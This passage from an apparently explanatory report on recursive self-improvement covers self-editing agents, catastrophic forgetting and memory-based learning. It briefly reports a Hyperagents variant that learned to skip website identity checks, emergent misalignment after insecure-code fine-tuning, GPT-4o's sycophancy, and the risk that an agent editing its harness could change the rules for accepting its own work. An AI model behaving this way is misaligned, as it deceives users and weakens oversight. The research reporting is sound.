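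The pooled rating still doesn't measure editing skill. An agent's descendants may do well because it edits well or because they inherited good code. An agent with many descendants also has more chances of producing one with a high score. These differences hardly matter when choosing where to search, but they matter a great deal when judging whether the system is getting better at improving itself.

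Wang and colleagues also compared the three systems, giving each the same starting agent and up to 800 test attempts. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench, from 40.0% | Polyglot, from 20.3% | Computer time on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
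| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is only two tasks out of 60. SICA was at a disadvantage in this comparison because after 360 attempts it kept running into errors from overlong prompts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage in computer time is larger, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better agents.

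A longer run produced firmer evidence of improvement. After 8,000 test attempts on the full SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the edited agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version. The leading human-designed agent, using the same model, solved 39.6%, or about one task fewer than the edited agent. The edits were therefore useful beyond the original test, but none of these experiments included a fixed improver, so it is unclear whether the edited agents had become better editors.

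### Whether the gains shrink

The size of successive gains determines how far a self-editing system can go. In the earlier model of friction, each gain was a fixed multiple of the last. If that multiple, *r*, is less than 1, the gains add up to a limit:

total gain = first gain / (1 − *r*)

With a first gain of 10 points and *r* = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. With *r* = 0.9, the limit is 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

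Gains can shrink every round while their total grows without limit. If the gain in round *n* is 10/*n* points, the first four gains are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, but the total passes 50 points in round 83 and keeps rising. This is only possible on a scale without a ceiling, such as the length of task an agent can complete. A test scored out of 100% limits the total gain, however good the agent is at improving itself.

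Current results mostly show a large first gain and small later ones. *CoEvoBench* (2026) tests how well language models develop an agent's harness and train its model. In 25 of the 28 runs that improved on the starting system and in which an audit found no problems, the first gain was the largest. In runs with at least five candidates, the share of later candidates that set a new best fell by more than half from the first half of the run to the second.

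One would expect that second result if the candidates did not build on each other at all. When scores vary randomly around the same average, the *n*th candidate has a 1/*n* chance of being the best so far. After the first candidate, the next four would set 1.28 records on average and the four after that only 0.55, a fall of 57%. The decline therefore suggests that the models gained little from starting from a better system, which is a problem for recursion, but it doesn't show that they ran out of possible improvements.

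*CoEvoBench* also describes a run with two late gains. In both cases, the researcher revised the harness and then retrained the model to suit it. *RSI-Env* (2026) reports a similar sequence on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. An agent edited its harness, and its score rose from 82.0% to 85.0%. The edited agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, and the score rose to 88.0%.

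Two gains of three points each would fit *r* = 1, but they are too few to establish a trend. They also came from different methods, and the original agent might have written equally good training examples. In other experiments, *RSI-Env* found that gains on a target benchmark sometimes came with losses on others, and that stronger models did not consistently get better results as outside improvers.

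Even steady gains would not be enough to show recursion. In AIDE²'s main run, the commercial agent made every edit and never changed, yet the system found seven successive improvements, five in the first half of the run and two in the second. Gains depend on how many good edits remain as well as on the editor's skill, so they can shrink while the editor improves or hold steady while it stays the same.

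### Systems that change the improver

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) uses an especially simple form of recursion. Its improver is a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, and uses a language model to look for a better version. STOP runs the improver on its own code. According to *Dalek*, average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. A weak model can evidently make its improver worse, and the next round starts from that worse version.

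Hyperagents puts the agent that does the tasks and the agent that edits it in a single program. The system can edit all of this program, so it can change more of its improvement procedure than the Darwin Gödel Machine can. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* says that the system "comes close" to recursion, because changes such as better memory storage helped in later runs and on other tasks. Because the scoring code stays outside the system's control, the post stops short of calling it recursive. By the definition used here, a system with fixed scoring code can still be recursive, but its revised improver has to outperform the original one.

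Editing the improver can also make mistakes last longer. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave Hyperagents a benchmark with misleading security tasks. The system added an instruction to skip a standard check of websites' identities. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

Srikanth and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether a better agent is also a better editor. They replaced the commercial agent that did the editing with one of the agents that AIDE² had discovered. The discovered agent had a clear advantage at the tasks, and it continued to find acceptable edits, but they could not tell whether it was better at editing than the commercial agent. Both the editing and the tasks added noise, and more runs would have been too expensive.

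| System | What can change | Evidence that the changed improver is better |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's own code | Performance rose with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent that carries out the edits | It beat a fixed improver by 10 and 11 points, at more than twice the cost on SWE-bench |
| SICA | The agent that proposes and carries out the edits | Wang and colleagues' comparison had no fixed improver |
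| Hyperagents | The task agent and the procedure that edits it | Some changes helped in later runs and on other tasks |
| AIDE² | The task agent, and the editor in a separate test | The new editor was not clearly different from the commercial agent |

In the *MetaSkill-Evolve* experiments on text skills, revising the improvement policy also helped. This further supports recursion, but the experiments tested only one level of revision.

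People still do much of the improving in some systems. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which an agent developed skills for a robot. Over the same period, people made 113 repairs to the harness, about twice the number of accepted changes the agent made to its library of skills. Most of the repairs corrected what the agents were told, remembered or were rewarded for. The agent was the first to diagnose several of these faults, by refusing a task and explaining why, but it could not edit the faulty part of the system. Giving it that power might speed up improvement, but would also let it change the rules for accepting its own work.

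### An experiment to test for recursion

To separate skill at editing from the advantage of inheriting better code, an experiment could freeze two improvers, the original and the revised one, and have each edit its own copy of the same third agent. Both improvers would use the same underlying model and have the same budget, with failed edits and tests counted toward it. The resulting agents would also get the same budget for each task, and would be evaluated on tests that neither improver had used. For comparison, a simple search would spend the whole budget making many independent edits to the starting agent and keep the best one.

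Pu and colleagues recommend such matched comparisons, with the total cost counted separately. Suppose the revised improver cost $20,000 to create. Given another $10,000 to run, it raises an agent's score by eight points, while the original improver raises it by five for the same $10,000. The revised improver is better at that budget, but a developer with only one agent to improve might do just as well by spending the full $30,000 on running the original. The experiment should therefore also test the original improver with $30,000.

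Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot experiment three times, and the final scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, comparing two improvers would take about ten runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. At $10,000 a run, that would cost about $200,000. Cheaper tests would reduce the cost a great deal, since Zhang and colleagues spent about $5 on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini, compared with $350 on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude.

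One win for the revised improver would show that the system had improved its improvement procedure once. Testing whether the process continues would require the revised improver to produce a third improver, which would edit another copy of the same starting agent. If the three improvers raised the agent's score by 5, 8 and 11 points, the ability to improve would still be growing. If they raised it by 5, 8 and 8 points, that ability would have stopped growing after one revision. A shortage of easy edits could not be the reason, because all three improvers started with the same agent.

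## Keeping changes to a model's weights

An agent that edits its own harness can store an improvement in a few lines of code. Training instead changes weights that many abilities share, so training a network on something new can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses abilities it learned earlier.

### Why one update disturbs other abilities

A network with two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. An old task has the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and a new task has (1, 0). Suppose the network's answer to the old task is right and its answer to the new task is too low by 1. If the training loss covers only the new task, training adds 1 to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. This corrects the new answer but raises the old one by 0.6, an error the loss doesn't measure.

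A better change is to add 1 to the first weight and subtract 0.75 from the second. This also corrects the new answer, and it leaves the old one as it was, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Training would find this solution if the data included the old task. A network can therefore forget a task even when one set of weights could handle all of its tasks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), which reviews research on forgetting, cites a theoretical result of this kind.

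Small losses matter when updates are frequent. If an ability keeps 99% of its strength at each update, after 100 updates it has

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37% left. To keep 90% after 100 updates, it must keep about 99.9% each time. Losses that small are almost impossible to see one by one. If an ability starts at 70%, the first loss is 0.07 points, and by the test-size formula used earlier, detecting it would take about 6.7 million questions for each version. After 100 updates the score would be near 63%, and about 770 questions would reveal the decline. Developers therefore need to compare each version with a much older one as well as with its predecessor.

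This calculation assumes that every update does the same proportional damage. In practice, related training can restore an ability, and losses may level off.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model choose how to update its own weights. When the model receives a passage, it writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. A program fine-tunes the model on the passage and this list, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing the text. The program rates the self-edit by how many questions the updated model answers correctly.

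SEAL uses these results to teach the model to write better self-edits. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and SEAL tried each one with three random seeds. It then trained the model to write the best self-edit for each passage. Each round took 750 small fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two H100 processors.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on questions about new passages, after learning them one at a time or 200 together.

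| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's list | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's list | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so the form of the material mattered a lot. A 7-billion-parameter model also learned to write slightly more useful training material for itself than GPT-4.1 did. But asking the model for a longer list, without SEAL's training, raised its single-passage score to 49.3%, more than SEAL achieved with the standard prompt. One round of SEAL's training with the longer-list prompt raised the score to 52.4%, and after a second round it was 51.8%. The model may therefore have partly learned to write more, although SEAL's training helped with every prompt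 that Zweiger and colleagues tried.

The model can also choose update settings. On visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, its self-edits specified the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and how to transform the examples. After training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The researchers used only eight test puzzles, which they had selected because the model could solve them with good settings. The model solved all eight with settings chosen by people.

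SEAL improves part of its own improvement procedure by getting better at writing the material it learns from, but people set the rest. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL restricts it to training data and settings for a fixed update method. SEAL's training also needs questions with known answers for every passage.

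Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a stream of passages and updated it after each one. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though the model did not collapse. One possible reason is that SEAL's reward measures only how well the model learned the latest passage, so a self-edit loses no reward for damaging older knowledge. The researchers suggest penalising such losses, which would mean testing old knowledge after every trial update. Each trial already takes 30 to 45 seconds, much longer than most reinforcement-learning rewards take to calculate.

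### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning usually trains it on its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning raised scores on the new task and barely changed scores on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lowered scores on the unrelated benchmarks much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

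Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the updated model π, averaged over inputs *x* from the new task:

D = average over *x* of Σ π₀(*y* | *x*) × log [π₀(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)]

where the sum covers all possible answers *y*.

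One of their experiments used images of handwritten digits and counted any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the original network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 20% and "9" 20%. Reinforcement learning can lower "9" to 1% and keep the ratio of "4" to "8" the same, giving "4" about 74% and "8" about 25%. The divergence from the original network is then 0.43. If the label used in supervised training happens to be "8", the result might instead be 98% for "8" and 1% for each of the others. Both networks are right 99% of the time, but the second has a divergence of 2.74.

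In the digit experiment, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models for 71%. The total size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning with the correct digit labels closest to the original network's behaviour, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. On science questions, reinforcement learning kept its advantage even when the model learned only from its correct attempts, so the advantage came from training on the model's own answers rather than from penalising wrong ones.

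Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. Their main experiments covered one new task at a time. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter image-and-text model on five tasks in succession: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They favoured recent tasks that were unfamiliar to the model.

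With GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, accuracy averaged 59.3% just after the model learned each task and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. These averages include the last task, which had no later training to cause forgetting. On the other four, the average loss was 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The model trained with GRPO finished at 15.3% on navigation, lower than before any training.

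The model also lost abilities that none of the five tasks had taught. Its average on 11 outside tests fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's smaller loss would still be too large for a long series of updates. It is equivalent to keeping 97.7% of the score at each update, and at that rate only about a tenth of the original score would remain after 100 updates, though guessing would keep multiple-choice scores above that.

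Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence should be measured on old tasks, because a model can change little on new inputs and a lot on old ones. They prove that, for answers of up to *H* tokens and rewards with a range of *B*,

change in old-task performance ≤ *B* × √(*H* × *D*_old / 2)

where *D*_old is the average divergence per token on the old task. The limit is very loose. With 500-token answers and rewards from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.004 per token already allows a complete loss. In practice, the difficulty is knowing which old tasks to measure, since a language model has far more abilities than anyone can list. That is why a measure on the new task would be so convenient.

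Other evidence on that measure is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) fine-tuned models on new documents and compared the divergence with losses in mathematics and instruction following. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, but each came from only six data points, so they neither confirm nor refute the law.

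*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model, supervised training on new data alone eventually eliminates the old behaviour, while reinforcement learning that penalises divergence can preserve it. But the target for reinforcement learning in that analysis explicitly includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* points out that the result of a similar analysis depends on the targets as well as the training methods.

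In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares a student trained this way with a model that succeeds equally often but otherwise stays as close as possible to its original answers. The student may have moved further from its original answers by copying the teacher's preferences among equally correct ones. If the divergence law is right, it would then forget more. The paper assumes this law and does not test it.

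### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. If one example in ten is old, training takes about 11% more compute than it would on the new examples alone. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses a simplified model in which supervised training on this mix keeps the old behaviour at exactly 10% of outputs. That result applies when two behaviours compete for the same prompts. A request for a French translation looks very different from a request for Python code, so a real model can learn both from unequal shares of the data. Replay requires the old data, which a customer adapting someone else's model rarely has. For skills learned by reinforcement learning, it also requires the old tasks and their evaluators.

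Developers can instead limit what an update can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added module, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a module of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the module restores the original model exactly. But if hundreds of lessons are stored in separate modules, developers must either merge the modules, which can interfere with one another, or find a way to select the right one. LoRA also doesn't always prevent forgetting within a module. SEAL used it and still got worse at earlier tasks as it was trained on new ones.

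Padmanabhan and colleagues used LoRA and other methods to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news articles, then tested how well it knew the articles and whether it had kept its earlier abilities.

| Training method | New facts | Instruction following | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
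| Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| DiSC | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

DiSC, their own method, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher reads the start of an article and predicts the next sentence. The student sees only that sentence and learns to match the teacher's predictions, so it learns what the earlier text adds. DiSC taught the most new facts, but it preserved no more of the older abilities than training with a lower learning rate did. The researchers chose the learning rates for those two methods partly by results on the older abilities but did not tune LoRA this way, so LoRA may look worse than it is.

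The losses were largest in abilities that the model had gained after pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B had scored 27.4% in mathematics before its post-training, so ordinary fine-tuning on news erased the whole improvement. Across seven tests, the size of a post-training gain correlated with its later loss at 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. This is a problem for self-improvement, because the most recently acquired abilities seem to be the most fragile. Even DiSC kept only 89% of the mathematics score, and ten successive proportional losses of that size would leave 31% of it.

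Sparse updates protect particular weights. After each task, CPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, finds the weights that moved most and adds them to a protected set. Later training pays a penalty for moving them:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × average |change in a protected weight|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the size of each change, rather than its square, encourages most protected weights to stay almost exactly where they were. On the five image tasks, average accuracy fell only from 69.7% just after learning to 67.3% at the end. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final score of 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

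CPO needs no old data and adds very little computation. It raised the average on the 11 outside tests from 59.5% to 64.3%, but the score on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%. The set of protected weights also grows with each task. If each task added an independently chosen 1% of the weights, 100 tasks would protect 63% of them, which might make it harder for the model to learn anything new. The experiments covered only five tasks, too few to reveal this problem.

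In Nested Learning, the Google design mentioned earlier, the fast weights can learn recent material, while a short run of unusual data affects the slow weights less. The slow weights must still change for new learning to last for years, so the design reduces but does not remove the conflict between learning new material and keeping the old.

Some methods edit single facts without most of the usual training. They locate the weights that seem to produce a fact, such as who runs a company, and change them directly. One edit usually does little harm, but the harm from many edits accumulates. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues applied two such methods to many facts in sequence. The models lost earlier edits and other abilities gradually at first, then abruptly.

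Null-space editing, which Zweiger and colleagues suggest for SEAL, allows only weight changes that don't alter the outputs for a set of old inputs. In the two-weight network, it would find the harmless change of +1 and −0.75. But a second, independent old input would rule out any change to that network. There can be at most 4,096 independent constraints on a matrix with 4,096 inputs, so the editor has to choose what to protect. Padmanabhan and colleagues also object that new knowledge rarely comes as a list of facts. Someone has to extract the facts from documents, and a skill such as debugging may not be expressible as facts.

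### Changes in behaviour that ability tests miss

An update can leave a model as capable as before and still make it behave worse. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on ordinary school mathematics with a wide range of training settings. Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the models diverged from their starting versions, though larger models lost less. Pu and colleagues add that both accumulated experience and harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety, so a self-improving system could become less safe without anyone giving it harmful material.

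Narrow training can also produce bad behaviour that is absent from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers were then misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data said the insecure code was for a computer-security class, so it depended on what the code implied about the model's intentions. A test of programming skill could not have revealed this difference between the two models.

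The same difficulty arose in a real product in 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that several changes that had each looked beneficial had probably caused the problem together. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

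OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it had kept a copy and people had noticed the fault quickly. A loop that updated itself every hour might have built 72 further versions in three days. Going back would then also undo all the useful changes, unless the developer could repeat them without the harmful one.

### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

Laboratories can start each new model from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and train it on old and new material together. Each release then has the side effects of only one training run, rather than those of every previous update. This is the strongest reply to the claim that forgetting prevents AI systems from improving, and it works as long as the laboratory has kept its data and can wait for the model to be retrained.

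The cost depends on how much of the training the laboratory repeats. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives a total of 2.788 million processor-hours for training the model, which is about 57 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 processors and about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Post-training took only 5,000 of those hours, less than 0.2%, so repeating only that stage would have taken little computing, though reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. The total excludes the cost of earlier experiments, staff and data.

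Padmanabhan and colleagues say it is infeasible to add knowledge to a pretrained model and then repeat post-training. That is reasonable for a university or an ordinary company, but less so for the laboratory that built the model, which already has the data, evaluators and computers.

Frequent retraining becomes expensive. If each lesson adds one unit of training material, training on 100 lessons one at a time takes 100 units. Retraining on all the lessons so far after each new one takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units, while doing so after every ten takes 550. Waiting saves money but delays the use of each lesson, and developers still have to repeat the release tests after each retraining.

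Some products do update from use much faster. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, described one in *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025). Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and it was then handling over 400 million requests a day. Accepted suggestions earn a reward, rejected ones a penalty, and silence earns nothing. In the company's example, the values are 0.75, −0.25 and 0, so if *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

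0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion from Cursor's model has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their responses, a step that took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

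This shows that rapid updates from real use are practical. But Tab has one narrow job, immediate feedback and an enormous number of users, and it can safely forget anything that doesn't help it predict edits. Acceptance also measures only what a programmer wants at that moment, so it can't show whether the code causes trouble a month later. A general model that runs research projects would have far fewer outcomes to learn from and many more abilities to preserve.

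### A test over hundreds of updates

A convincing test would give a general model at least 200 updates in sequence, with the compute for each update fixed in advance. The updates would mix new facts, skills and corrections, and their order would vary across several runs. A comparison model would train on all the material together, starting from the original checkpoint. If the update method had solved forgetting, the models updated in sequence would match the comparison model's final scores.

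The evaluation would need to cover old abilities, every new lesson, and behaviours such as honesty and refusing harmful requests. It should report the worst losses as well as the average, since CPO had a higher average despite a 19-point fall on one test. Developers would choose some of the tests only after the last update, so that nobody could specifically protect the abilities they measure. To keep 98% of an ability through 200 updates, the model would have to keep 99.99% of it at each update.

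A model could pass the memory tests by learning almost nothing, so the researchers would also test how quickly it learns. They would give the final model and a fresh copy of the original the same new subject, with the same data and training budget. If the final model learned more slowly, the updates would have protected its old knowledge but reduced its ability to learn. For recursive self-improvement, the final model should learn faster than the copy, and it should still do so after another 200 updates.

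## Keeping lessons outside the weights

The main alternative to training is to store experience as text or code that the model can read later, leaving the weights unchanged. An agent might keep a page of notes, a searchable collection of memories, or a library of skills, which are instructions or short programs for particular kinds of task. It might also edit its own permanent prompt. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes memory tools that let a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations.

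*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to keep lessons in notes rather than train them into the weights. People can read the notes, different models can share them, and experts can delete wrong or outdated ones. A note is also available as soon as the next session starts, and a developer can test it by running the agent with and without it. A bad note can make an agent behave worse, but it can't erase an ability from the weights.

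Consider an assistant that books flights through an airline's software. A customer forgets to give a date, the assistant guesses one, and the booking is wrong. The lesson is to ask when the date is missing. It will help only if the assistant writes it correctly, can find it when another date is missing, opens it and then follows it:

expected benefit = gain when followed × P(written correctly) × P(found) × P(opened) × P(followed)

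Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose following the lesson would raise the success rate on such requests by 20 percentage points, and the four probabilities are 90%, 80%, 96% and 80%. The expected benefit is about 11 points. If the assistant opens the same note only 25% of the time, the benefit falls to about 3 points.

### Writing the lesson

Writing notes depends on credit assignment because the assistant first has to work out what went wrong. If it concludes that it should confirm every booking with the customer, the note will prevent the original mistake but annoy customers who already gave a date.

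*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system designed to learn from failures as well as successes. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory. Lessons from successful attempts raised this to 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%.

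Across all 684 WebArena tasks, the system raised scores by 8.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised scores by 4.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These gains are useful, given that the system used only about 4% more tokens per task.

The judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping attempts. In simulations, success rates were similar at judge accuracies from 70% to 90%, perhaps because a lesson can be sensible even when the verdict behind it is wrong. For example, an agent wrongly told that its search failed might still write down that it should check the filters.

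Notes don't help on every task. Zhang and colleagues tested their note-taking system, ACE, on labelling terms in financial documents. Notes the agent wrote as it worked, without access to the correct answers, lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. When the agent had access to the answers, accuracy rose to 76.7%. On a second financial test, which involved calculations, notes written without the answers raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5%. The difference might arise because an agent can check a calculation more easily than a choice among 139 labels.

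More attempts at the same task can also improve the lessons. When Ouyang and colleagues had the model compare five attempts at each shopping task before writing anything, the average success rate of a single attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Comparing attempts gives the model some evidence about which choices separated the successes from the failures, but making five attempts takes about five times as much compute as making one.

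### Rewriting that erases the notes

Some systems have a language model rewrite the whole set of notes after each task, and each rewrite can leave something out. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier memory system, on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated email, file and other applications. After 60 steps the notes contained 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no notes.

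A rewrite like this could easily lose the flight assistant's lesson. Even a summary that kept it as "check booking details carefully" would lose the instruction to ask the customer. The AppWorld collapse is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen, but nothing in the rewriting procedure prevents them.

ACE avoids the problem by storing each lesson as a separate item, with its own identifier and counts of how often the model found it helpful or harmful. The model attempts the task under one prompt, extracts lessons from the attempt under a second, and drafts a few new items under a third. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, so the model never rewrites the existing items. The code also compares items by meaning and removes near-duplicates.

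On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when it prepared notes in advance from training tasks with known answers. Without those answers, it reached 57.2%. GEPA, a method that searches for a better prompt, reached 46.4% and needed 1,434 trial runs, compared with 357 for ACE. When ACE started with no notes and learned during the test, it scored 56.1%, four points more than Dynamic Cheatsheet.

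Besides making small additions, ACE differed by using a separate step to extract lessons and going through the training tasks several times. With neither feature, it still scored 55.1%, which preserved three quarters of the full gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that long notes aren't always useful, since a puzzle with one fixed strategy may need only a single rule.

### Finding the right lesson

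ACE keeps detailed notes and lets the model decide what is relevant. ReasoningBank instead searches for past tasks similar to the current one and adds their lessons to the prompt. By default it uses only the most similar past task. Using more made results worse on the shopping tasks, where success fell from 49.7% with one past task to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. The drop from one to four is about ten tasks out of 187, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but there is no sign that using more past tasks helped.

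The two results are compatible. ACE's notes all concern one set of applications or one kind of document, so most are likely to be relevant, whereas ReasoningBank's fourth most similar experience may have little to do with the task. *GenericAgent* (2026) gives two reasons irrelevant text does harm. It takes up some of the model's limited attention, and models have more trouble retrieving information from the middle of a long text than from either end. A larger context window makes room for more notes without solving either problem.

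A growing library of skills makes the search harder too. Suppose each irrelevant skill has a 0.05% chance of ranking above the right one. The right one then comes first 95% of the time with 100 irrelevant skills, 61% with 1,000, and 8% with 5,000. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that a growing library can lower task performance, and that some of the added skills are flawed procedures. An agent that never removes anything could therefore get worse as it gains experience, even if most of what it learns is correct.

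Dividing the library by subject would leave fewer skills to search, but the skills most easily confused with each other are usually in the same subject. For the flight assistant, a request with a missing date looks almost identical to a complete one, so a similarity search may return "ask the customer" for both.

### When a lesson for one task spoils another

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested almost exactly this situation. In the first group of tasks, users left out information and the agent had to ask for it. In the second, the agent used the same software, but users had supplied all the information it needed, and unnecessary questions counted against it. The agent learned from 50 tasks of the first kind and then 50 of the second, without being told that the tasks had changed.

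The experiment compared three methods, all using Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank retrieved lessons from the most similar past task, GEPA rewrote a section of the prompt that applied to every task, and Meta-Harness could edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code. The table gives success rates on separate test tasks. Before any learning, the agent succeeded on 53.8% of the requests with missing details and 77.3% of the complete ones.

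| Method | Missing details, after the first 50 tasks | Missing details, after all 100 tasks | Complete requests, after all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 66.3% | 58.3% | 81.8% |
| GEPA | 69.3% | 56.3% | 83.8% |
| Meta-Harness | 63.3% | 65.3% | 75.3% |

GEPA lost 13.0 of the 15.5 points it had gained on the first group, and ReasoningBank lost 8.0 of 12.5. Meta-Harness kept its gain but ended two points below where it started on complete requests. Each score averages eight attempts at each of 50 tasks, so chance variation between attempts could contribute a standard error of up to 2.5 points. The GEPA and ReasoningBank losses are much larger than that, but the Meta-Harness loss may be noise.

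Learning one subject through a shared prompt also hurt performance on unrelated subjects. After GEPA learned from simulated science experiments, its success on complete software requests, which it had not yet practised, fell 5.5 points. Its success recovered once it practised those requests. In another sequence, GEPA gained 7.5 points on questions about a Formula 1 database, then finished two points below its starting score after learning from two other databases.

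ReasoningBank's separate memories protected better against forgetting when the subjects were very different, and none occurred between science experiments, software requests and database questions. But on a new subject, it still retrieved whichever memories were most similar, which sometimes lowered the score.

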